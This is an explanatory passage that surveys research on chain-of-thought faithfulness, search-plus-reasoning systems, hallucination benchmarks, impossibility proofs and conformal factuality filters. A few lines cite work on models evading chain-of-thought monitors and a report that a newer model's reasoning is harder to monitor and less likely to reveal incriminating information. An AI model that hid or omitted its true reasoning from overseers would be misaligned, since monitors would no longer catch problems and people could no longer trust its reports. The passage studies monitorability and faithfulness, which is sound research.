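In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models needed their written steps to reach their answers. In some runs, they cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer from what was left. In others, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the original steps.

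The models relied on their chains considerably more for some tasks than for others, and this reliance was not strongly related to how much the chain improved accuracy. They relied on their chains most for a set of algebra problems and a set of logic questions. The researchers suggest the models may have been less able to do these tasks without a chain.

The inserted-mistake test is harder to interpret for current models because they correct errors. A model that corrects the mistake in writing and then gives its original answer has used its chain, even though the answer didn't change. Truncating the chain avoids this problem because it adds no error.

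Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when a reasoning model settles on its answer. They truncated the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at successive points and tried to determine the final answer in three ways: making the model answer immediately, having another model read the text so far, and training a probe, a small program that predicts the answer from the numbers inside the network.

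On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 R1 chains, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence was high from the beginning, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

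On the harder GPQA questions, the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates of increase, with zero meaning that the text kept pace with the model's internal state. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. Much of the text therefore contributed little to the answer. But some of the apparent second thoughts were genuine. Per step, R1 reconsidered or backtracked about twice as often in chains where the probe was less confident. On a question about Python, it changed its answer after writing that two versions of the language differed, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

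### Which steps made the difference

Even when a model uses its chain, the text may not show which steps mattered. In a geometry example from Du and colleagues, a model writes that it could recheck the problem setup, and later that it may have misplaced point A. To measure the effects of these similar-looking steps, the researchers restarted the model many times from before and after each one and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. Rechecking the setup made no difference, but the step about point A raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%.

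They repeated this on mathematics problems with small Qwen3 models, using 50 continuations at every step. For the smallest model, with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether other models could pick out these consequential steps from the text alone. Without special training, even the best model scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Trained critics did better on chains with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked as most important, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the maximum of about 61%. On chains with correct answers, only 8% to 16% were, against a maximum of 72%. The critics may have done better on wrong answers partly because those chains often contain an obvious turning point, where the model suddenly states an answer.

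The experiment casts doubt on any method that relies on a reader, human or machine, to find the decisive step. It doesn't show that 98% of steps are useless, because a step can be necessary without being consequential in this sense. If a model always works out one part of a problem correctly, writing that part down doesn't change the probability of its answer, though the answer may depend on that part.

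Models also have trouble judging from the text whether a chain is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model that read only the text averaged 57.5% accuracy over five sets of chains in the Qwen3 experiments, where guessing would give 50%. A method that read the network's internal states averaged 74.9%, but people who use a commercial model don't have access to those states.

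### When the model needs its chain

A chain of thought is more informative when the model can't do the task without it, as Emmons and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Du and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

There is a good reason to expect this. A model can solve the pencil problem in one pass, so the steps it writes need not affect its answer. But in Sinha and colleagues' addition task, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond about six numbers when they had to answer directly. To add a hundred numbers, such a model has to write down intermediate results and use them to reach the answer.

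Consistent with this, R1's text tracked its internal state on the harder questions, and Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in almost every chain on hard competition problems, but in fewer chains on easy ones. Shen and colleagues' experts seem to have found the opposite on logic questions, judging 38% of chains unfaithful on hard problems and 18% on easy ones. But on the hard problems they mainly marked skipped steps and contradictions, so the increase may reflect invalid reasoning more than hidden reasoning.

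A chain can be necessary and still leave something out, such as the influence of a job applicant's name.

The hint tests are also limited, because an unmentioned hint doesn't show that the rest of the chain is false or unused. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this argument and adds a check for chains that fail the hint test. It replaces the whole chain with three dots and leaves the hint in the prompt. If the answer changes, the model was using the chain as well as the hint, so the chain shows part of what produced the answer.

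How much a chain of thought reveals can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the model is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain.

### What a reader can establish

Unfaithfulness does no harm if a reader can confirm that the chain proves its answer. In Young's experiment, every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so any chain that fully argued for the hinted option must have contained a false statement or an invalid step. A perfect checker would have found the error without knowing about the hint.

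Checking the written steps is rarely easy. The reasoning chains in Du and colleagues' experiments had hundreds of steps, and some had more than a thousand. A reader also needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a false premise, and someone who does might work out the answer faster alone.

An invalid step is a reason to doubt the answer, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong. The main argument still held in 22 of the 24 chains that contained an error but reached the correct answer. The reader has to work out whether the conclusion depends on the faulty step.

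Written steps can't prove some answers, such as which of two job applicants to choose. Finding an influence that the chain leaves out then takes an experiment, such as swapping the applicants' names and running the model again several times. If the recommendation tends to follow the name, the chain has left out a cause. If it doesn't, the test has ruled out a large effect of those names, but not of the applicants' ages or the order in which the model read their applications.

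## Search and reasoning in one system

Most current assistants combine retrieval with a chain of thought. A reasoning model with a search tool reasons about the question, writes a query, reads the results, reasons about them, and then either searches again or answers. Each technique could make up for a weakness of the other, since search supplies facts that reasoning alone can't, and reasoning can produce a better query than the user's own words. Errors can also pass between them, because a mistaken reasoning step can lead to a search for the wrong thing, and an inaccurate page can give later steps a false premise.

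### The loop

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, describe the loop as a series of choices. The system keeps a memory, *M*, which at first holds only the user's question. At each step *t*, the model samples an action *a* from probabilities that depend on what the memory holds:

aₜ ~ π(a | Mₜ)

The model can search, use another tool, write a piece of reasoning, or stop. The program adds the results of each search and the conclusion of each piece of reasoning to the memory. When the model stops, it writes its answer from everything in the memory.

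In a typical assistant, this memory is the context, so the model chooses an action by the same token-by-token sampling that produces any other output. The context can contain both a sentence from a government website and a guess the model made two steps earlier, and nothing in the formula marks one as more reliable than the other. The context also grows with every search, and Mishra and colleagues note that models often ignore relevant material in the middle of a long context. Some systems summarise or delete older text to keep the context short, which can remove a qualification, just as chunking can.

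Early iterative search systems ran a query at fixed intervals, such as after a set number of tokens, whether or not the model needed a fact. Two methods from 2022 tied the searches to the model's reasoning. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", gave a model examples that alternated between written thoughts and actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page. IRCoT used each new sentence of the chain of thought as the next search query.

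Both relied mainly on prompting. Search-R1, from 2025, instead used reinforcement learning to train the model to run the loop. The model attempts a question, searching as often as it chooses, and a program rewards the attempt if the final answer matches the known one. Training adjusts the weights based only on the tokens the model wrote, so that it learns to search rather than to reproduce the retrieved text. As with chains of thought, when the reward depends only on the final answer, a run that searched badly and guessed right earns the same reward as one that found the fact.

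### One question, two outcomes

The best-known example from the ReAct paper asks which device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that Apple first made the remote for. The program's name isn't in the question, so a single search is unlikely to find the page with the answer. The model went through these steps:

1. It looked up the Apple Remote and learned that the program was Front Row, a media player.
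2. It looked up "Front Row". No page had that exact title, so the tool returned a list of similar ones, including "Front Row (software)".
3. It reasoned that it needed the page about the software, and looked that up.
4. The page stated that the keyboard's function keys also control the program, and the model gave that answer, which is correct.

The third step repaired a failed search. A system that searched only once would have had to answer without that page.

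When the same model reasoned without a search tool, it assumed that Apple had made the remote for Apple TV and answered "iPhone, iPad, and iPod Touch". A model with a search tool could start from the same assumption without checking it, search for devices that can control an Apple TV, and find accurate pages that list iPhones and iPads. Its answer would still be wrong, even though it linked to genuine sources that supported every statement about Apple TV. A reader who checked the citations would find no fault with them, because the error is in the assumption that the model never looked up.

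The ReAct researchers, Yao and colleagues, also read a sample of wrong answers to two-step questions and recorded what had caused them:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Chain of thought alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning, including repeating the same step | 16% | 47% |
| Search found nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Correct answer that didn't match the expected wording | 28% | 29% |

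Search eliminated invented facts in this sample, but overall accuracy didn't improve. ReAct answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting alone. Because these totals were so close, faulty reasoning increased in number, not only as a share of errors. ReAct did better on the fact-checking test FEVER, where one look-up is often enough (60.9% against 56.3%). These results come from PaLM, a 2022 model, using a crude look-up tool. Current models are far better at both searching and reasoning.

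### How HalluHard works

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer and harder work. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The study of commercial legal research tools supplied 200 of the legal questions. The research questions are based on papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have only 5 to 30, so the models' training data probably covered all of them, but some only rarely.

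Another language model plays the user and writes follow-up questions until each conversation has three answers. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement supported by neither the model's training nor the documents in its context. They can't search a commercial model's training data for every claim, so they check the citations instead. A claim passes if the cited source exists, the citation details are correct, and the source supports everything the claim attributes to it. In their example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. But according to that paper, the answers should not change over time, so the claim failed.

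This test measures grounding, so it passes a claim copied accurately from a mistaken source and fails a true claim with a faulty citation. The automatic judge once rejected a reference because it gave an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. The test doesn't count claims without citations.

The judge is a program that uses a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. It picks out the cited claims, runs up to five rounds of searches for each one, and reads the sources in full, including PDFs. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge's results matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of verdicts about content, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. For 100 legal claims, the judge's results matched a person's on 94% of references and 86% of verdicts about content. Many of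 the disagreements were over how closely a source's wording had to match the claim, and the judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Errors by the judge could therefore explain a difference of a few points between two systems, but are unlikely to explain a much larger one.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each subject except coding and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 per subject. For coding, they used all 200 conversations and judged each answer as a whole. An answer failed if it installed or imported a nonexistent package or called a nonexistent function.

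### What search removed, and what it left

Only two of the configurations could search the web. These are their hallucination rates with and without it, as percentages of answers for coding and of claims for the other subjects:

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
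| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter. But the rate rose for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and for Opus on coding. With 600 coding answers and nearly 1,500 legal claims per model, increases of two or three points could be due to chance. Most of the rise for Opus came from one programming language, Elixir, where its rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. In R it stayed at 30.0%. It seems safest to conclude that search didn't help in these two cases.

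The rates are high because the benchmark is deliberately hard. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5-thinking with web search scores about 95% on SimpleQA, whose questions each have one short answer. HalluHard requires detailed answers on specialised subjects, with a source for every claim. Its figures don't represent everyday use, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

The researchers also separated bad references from content that the reference doesn't support. These are the failure rates for research questions, in percentages of claims:

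| Model | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |

With search, most references were real, since a model that has just found a paper can copy its title and authors. Search improved the content of the claims less. The content nearly always fails when the reference does, so the clearest measure is how often the content was wrong when the reference was right. That share, calculated from these rates and the overall ones, fell with search from about 74% to 24% for Opus, but only from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, nearly half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that cited a real, correctly described paper attributed something to it that the judge couldn't find there.

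One cause is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model can then read the title and perhaps a summary, but has to recall or guess the details. GPT retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources. These may be easier to work from, which probably explains much of Claude's lower rate. A specialist who needs the original paper could still find an encyclopedia article less useful, even if it supports every claim.

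### More reasoning, more turns

Reasoning reduced hallucinations in some models, but more reasoning didn't steadily reduce them further. Fan and colleagues varied the effort setting on the legal questions, without search:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucinated claims | Different references cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
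| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

For GPT-5.2, most of the benefit came from turning reasoning on, and medium effort did worse than low effort. Extra effort made almost no difference to Opus, and DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had nearly the same average across all four subjects (76.8% and 75.8%). Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong. The judge sampled at most five claims from each answer, so these rates don't show the full effect on a reader. An answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate has twice as many errors.

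In law, research and medicine, the rates also rose from the first answer in a conversation to the third. The researchers attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since a model writes each new answer with the whole conversation in its context. Sinha and colleagues found the same effect when they planted wrong totals in a conversation's history. To look for it in these conversations, Fan and colleagues counted how many of the wrong references in first answers to research questions came up again later. Without search, the share ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek's reasoning model (16 of 433) and Claude Opus 4.5 (10 of 256) to 20% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166), and was 12.5% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

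Repetition on this scale is a problem for someone who takes a second mention as confirmation. But it is too rare to explain the whole rise, at least for models like Opus, which repeated only one wrong reference in 25. A mistake can influence later answers without being repeated, and follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details than the opening ones. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. The user's next request may therefore affect the rate as much as the model's earlier mistakes.

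### Law students and research agents

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks using Vincent AI, a legal research tool with retrieval, or OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and, in most tasks, their productivity, which combines quality with speed. The significant productivity gains ranged from about 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and from about 34% to 140% for o1-preview.

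Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but included some hallucinations, such as cases that don't exist. Those using Vincent AI included about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. This is consistent with how the techniques work, since a chain of thought can develop an argument but can't look up whether a case is real. The researchers suggest that a tool combining retrieval and reasoning could do better than a tool with only one of them, but the trial didn't test one. Students could also correct a tool's output before handing it in, so the results reflect the combined performance of student and tool.

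Research agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research take the loop furthest, searching for many minutes and then writing a report of several pages with dozens of citations. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of such agents and of AI search engines, found that the share of citations that supported their statements ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The agents could cite sources for most of what they wrote, but on debatable questions they often presented only one side. At 80%, a report with 60 citations would have 12 that don't support the text. A reader would have to check all 60 to find them, and someone who commissioned the report to save time may not do that. *DeepTRACE* tested 2025 products, and current agents probably do better.

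### When the errors cancel and when they multiply

On average, adding search to a reasoning model helps. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on HalluHard was 58.8% with neither technique, 53.8% with reasoning alone, and 38.2% with both. No run used search without reasoning, so these figures can't show whether the two techniques do more together than their separate effects would suggest.

The accuracy of the answer depends largely on whether the model recognises a failed search. Suppose a question takes several searches, each relying on the fact found by the one before, and the first attempt at each finds the right page 80% of the time. If the model recognises a miss, it rewords the query, which works 60% of the time. If that also fails, it reports that it can't answer. If it doesn't recognise the miss, it takes a false fact from the wrong page and ends with a wrong answer.

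| Misses recognised | Two searches: right | Two searches: wrong | Five searches: right | Five searches: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | 70% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| 90% | 82% | 4% | 62% | 8% |

The system abstains in the remaining cases. The search engine is equally good in all three rows. With five searches, a model that recognises 90% of misses gives a wrong answer about one time in twelve, while a model that recognises 30% gives one about half the time.

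A search that returns a plausible page about the wrong person is harder to recognise as a failure than one that returns nothing, like the search for "Front Row". Models also have to recognise when they need to search. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones. They suggest that obscure items leave traces in the training data that make models more likely to guess. If a model decides whether to search in the same way, it may not search for facts it has only partly learned.

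Reasoning can make a model better or worse at detecting gaps in its knowledge. GPT-5.2-thinking abstained more than GPT-5.2, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. Search and reasoning should correct each other best in models that a chain of thought makes better at detecting these gaps.

Even then, a search can expose only errors related to its query. In the Apple Remote example, one query about the remote would have shown that Apple made it for Front Row. More queries about how to control an Apple TV would have returned accurate pages that made the wrong answer look better supported.

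## What it would take to guarantee an answer

Some researchers have tried to prove that no language model can avoid all errors. Others have built methods that give a limited guarantee, but these methods usually withhold some answers.

### A truth chosen to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) contains the best-known impossibility proof. It defines a "formal world" in which every input *s* has exactly one correct output, *f*(*s*), and *f* can be any function that a computer can calculate. It also treats a language model as a computable function, regardless of how the model works inside. A model hallucinates if, however many examples of *f* it trains on, its output still differs from *f*(*s*) for some input.

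The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists every model at every stage of training, and every possible question. This is one corner of such a list, with numbers as answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **9** |
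| Correct answer, by construction | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Each correct answer is the number on the diagonal plus 1, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on through the list. If the correct answer to question *i* instead differs from the answers of all of the first *i* models, each model is wrong about every question from its own place in the list onwards, and so makes infinitely many errors.

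There is a single *f* that all polynomial-time models get wrong. Xu and colleagues say these include all current models. They also prove that every computable model gets some *f* wrong, though the *f* may differ between models.

The construction defines the correct answers based on what the models answer, but real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on a model's output. So although the theorem rules out a model that could learn every computable function, it doesn't identify any real fact that a model must get wrong. Xu and colleagues also give examples of problems that take too long to solve. One is listing every 60-letter string of *a*s and *b*s, which no current model could do because there are more than 10¹⁸ of them.

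A model can get infinitely many questions wrong and still rarely make an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can be as close to zero as anyone likes. Both results can hold because some questions are much more likely than others. If only one question in a million were longer than 2,000 characters, a model that got all of those wrong and the rest right would be wrong about infinitely many questions but give only one wrong answer in a million.

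This theorem requires some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, but assumes nothing about the structure of language or truth. If no pattern connects the answers, a model has to learn each one from an example, and there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. "Enough data" may therefore be more than anyone could collect. The theorem is more useful for working out what causes errors. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

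The proof by Xu and colleagues also doesn't rule out a system that abstains. They note that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, but will hallucinate in some formal world if it answers even one question outside its training data. But a system that uses a calculator for 3 + 8 and declines every other question would be wrong only in a world where 3 + 8 isn't 11.

A chain of thought comes from the same computable function as the answer, so it can't eliminate that function's errors. Retrieval can supply information about *f* that wasn't in the training examples, so the theorem for computable models doesn't apply to it. If a collection held *f*(*s*) for every input *s*, the model could look up any answer the construction chose. Real collections are finite, so retrieval helps only with the questions they cover.

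### Errors that come from fitting language

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI prove a different limit, which does not depend on choosing the correct answers to contradict the model. It applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, and it assumes that the training text contains no errors.

They compare writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors. The test for this task is an even mix of valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and random plausible errors. Any language model can take the test by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors, and rejecting it otherwise. If *V* is the number of valid statements, the bound is

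error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here δ measures the model's miscalibration as the difference between how often it writes statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/*E* and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's fit to the text.

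For a perfectly calibrated model, where δ is zero, the proof is short:

1. Let *a* be the share of errors that the model wrongly accepts. There are *a* × *E* of them, each with a probability above 1/*E*, so the model writes one of them with a probability of at least *a*.
2. Let *b* be the share of valid text that it wrongly rejects. Because the model is calibrated, it writes statements it would reject with probability *b*. At most *V* of these are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/*E*, so valid statements account for at most *V*/*E*. The rest must be errors.
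3. The model therefore writes errors with a probability of at least *a* + *b* − *V*/*E*. Since half the test consists of errors and half of valid statements, its error rate on the test is (*a* + *b*)/2, which gives the bound.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nothing about a person's name distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so a model can't recognise the birthday of someone it has never read about. Facts that appear only once provide an estimate of how many such people there are. If a fifth of the birds someone has spotted are the only ones of their species so far, about a fifth of future sightings should be of new species. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts small terms, which lower the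 figure to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a version without prompts or abstention in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that all language models must hallucinate. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which writes "I don't know" whenever neither applies. It does so far more often than people do, so δ is large and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. A chatbot doesn't need to reproduce the distribution of human text, and later training often makes models less calibrated anyway. However, the researchers also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid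 output.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are graded for models guessing when they could abstain. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". This affects systems with retrieval too, because a guess still has a better expected score than an abstention when the search fails. Search also doesn't prevent miscounting. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

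One proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering and 0 by abstaining. The penalty makes abstaining the better choice in this case, but it does not guarantee that the answers the model does give are correct.

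### Filtering an answer claim by claim

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that can decide when to abstain and attach a guarantee to the result. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to individual claims, so that a system can withhold part of an answer and keep the rest. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and then splits its answer into separate claims.
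2. The system scores each claim by how likely it is to be true. One method has GPT-4 write five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim.
3. People mark the claims in the answers to a set of calibration questions as right or wrong. For each question, a program finds the lowest cutoff at which all the claims that remain are right, and stay right at any higher cutoff.
4. The program uses these cutoffs to choose one threshold for all future questions.
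5. For each new question, it deletes every claim that scores below the threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a text.

Suppose the answer to one calibration question has claims scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the one at 0.6 is wrong. The cutoff for that question has to be just above 0.6 to remove the wrong claim, which also removes the correct claim at 0.4.

With 99 calibration questions, the program sorts the 99 resulting cutoffs from lowest to highest. For an error target of 10%, it uses the cutoff in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that cutoff is 0.75, the program keeps only the claims in a new answer that score at least 0.75.

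The new question also has its own cutoff, which is unknown because nobody has marked its claims. If the question comes from the same source as the other 99, its cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. So there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than 0.75, in which case every remaining claim is right. The same 99 questions could support a target as low as 1%, but only by using their highest cutoff. A target of 0.1% would take at least 999 questions.

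This argument would hold even if the scores were random, but the system would have to delete far more to meet the same guarantee.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies contained no false claims, and raising that share to about 80% required deleting roughly half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by around 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing only about a tenth produced a similar gain.

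The filtered texts were shorter and vaguer. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter kept his job at *The Globe and Mail* and removed his date of birth and three supposed award nominations. One mathematics problem asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong and answered 3i. The filter kept the correct steps for the other two terms, but filtering can only remove invalid steps, not replace them, so it couldn't produce the correct sum, which is i.

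### What the average hides

The guarantee holds on average, over both new questions like the calibration ones and the choice of calibration questions. Mohri and Hashimoto split their datasets in half 1,000 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The average result was very close to the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each half had only 25 questions.

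An answer counts as correct if the filter removes all its claims. If the error target is 10% and the filter empties 60% of the answers, all the errors are in the other 40%, and up to a quarter of those could contain a false claim without breaking the guarantee.

"Correct" here also means whatever the people or programs marking the claims accept. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the method, used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to mark claims. On a sample of 200 claims, the model agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The model was therefore about as reliable as a person, but a 90% guarantee based on its labels means only that the labels would be favourable 90% of the time.

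### Guarantees for retrieval

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides a guarantee for a set of answers instead of a single one. It uses conformal prediction to choose a set of passages that should include the right one, uses it again to choose a set of answers for each passage, and then combines all the answers. If the set of passages omits the right one at most 4% of the time, and the answers drawn from the right passage omit the correct answer at most 6% of the time, the combined set contains a correct answer at least 90% of the time. The two failure rates can be added whether or not the failures are related.

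The guarantee assumes that the right passage is among the top 20 search results and that a correct answer is among 30 samples from the model. The argument for retrieval includes two similar premises, that the search finds the answer and that the model reports it. Li and colleagues tested TRAQ only on questions that met both conditions. If the right passage were among the top 20 for only 85% of real questions, and the system couldn't answer the others without it, a 90% guarantee would fall to about 77%.

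TRAQ also leaves the user with several answers to choose from. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the sets averaged between 5.9 and 12.6 distinct answers, depending on the dataset. When asked who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, the system returned Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. The set includes the correct answer, James Mason, but does not identify it as correct.

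*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) calculates an upper limit on a system's average "risk", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad an output is. If the average risk on 1,000 calibration questions is 0.20, the limit is about 0.23 with 95% confidence. The paper extends the method to questions that differ from the calibration questions by a limited amount. It also proves that retrieval lowers the limit if the retriever and the model are good enough, but the proof covers only a much simplified, single-layer network.

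The usefulness of this limit depends on how the operator measures risk. A typical measure is 1 minus the share of words that an output has in common with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "The shop accepts returns for 30 days" and the system writes "The shop accepts returns for 60 days". Six of the seven words match, so this wrong answer has a risk of only about 0.14. A low limit on this kind of risk guarantees similar wording on average, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers.

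A failed search can also break the guarantee. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal prediction to decide which retrieved passages to trust, with a target of 90%. In 13 sets of questions, the share for which at least one passage passed ranged from 61.4% to 97.9%. The two lowest figures came from financial questions, where the search often failed to put the right passage in its top ten. Calibration had used only the right passages that the search found, so it did not account for these failures. On the worst of these sets, discarding untrusted passages lowered the share of answers consistent with the reference from 65.3% to 49.7%. On a set where the search worked well, it raised this share from 53.0% to 59.5%.

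### When new answers differ from the calibration ones

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether claim filtering still works when its assumptions fail. They used biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. To exclude retrieval failures, they always gave the model a reference text from which it could work out the answer.

They first calibrated the filter separately on two sets of 50 examples, one from the same model that wrote the test answers and the other from GPT-4's claims in Mohri and Hashimoto's study. When the filter was calibrated on GPT-4's claims, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest in mathematics. The kinds of question were the same, so changing the model that writes the answers can be enough to invalidate a guarantee. An operator who upgrades the model therefore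 needs to calibrate again.

The researchers then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. They had GPT-5-nano write the false claims and kept only those that the model judged it could have written itself. The more false claims they added, the further the share of fully correct answers fell below the target. In mathematics, it fell steeply even at 10%. The test is deliberately harsh because the added errors were chosen to be convincing, and ordinary use may be easier. But this kind of filter works only if false claims tend to score lower than true ones, which is least likely when the errors are convincing.

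When 25% of the claims in both the calibration and the test answers were false replacements, the filter met its target again, but many more answers ended up empty. When only 10% of the calibration claims were false replacements, the filter still fell well short. An operator would therefore have to know in advance roughly how many convincing errors to expect.

### Calculators, program tests and proof assistants

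Conformal methods let a chosen share of errors through. An exact checker lets through none of the kind it checks for, because it applies fixed rules. A calculator is the simplest example, and a model that passes its sums to one doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

Programmers check code by running it on examples with known results. Passing these tests shows only that the code is correct on those examples. Suppose a model writes a function to find the largest number in a list. The function starts with 0 as its answer and replaces it whenever a number in the list is larger. It passes every test that contains a positive number, but given the list −3 and −1, it returns 0, which isn't in the list. If there are few enough possible inputs, a program can test them all. A function of two whole numbers from 0 to 255 has only 65,536 inputs, but a function that takes a list of any length has infinitely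 many.

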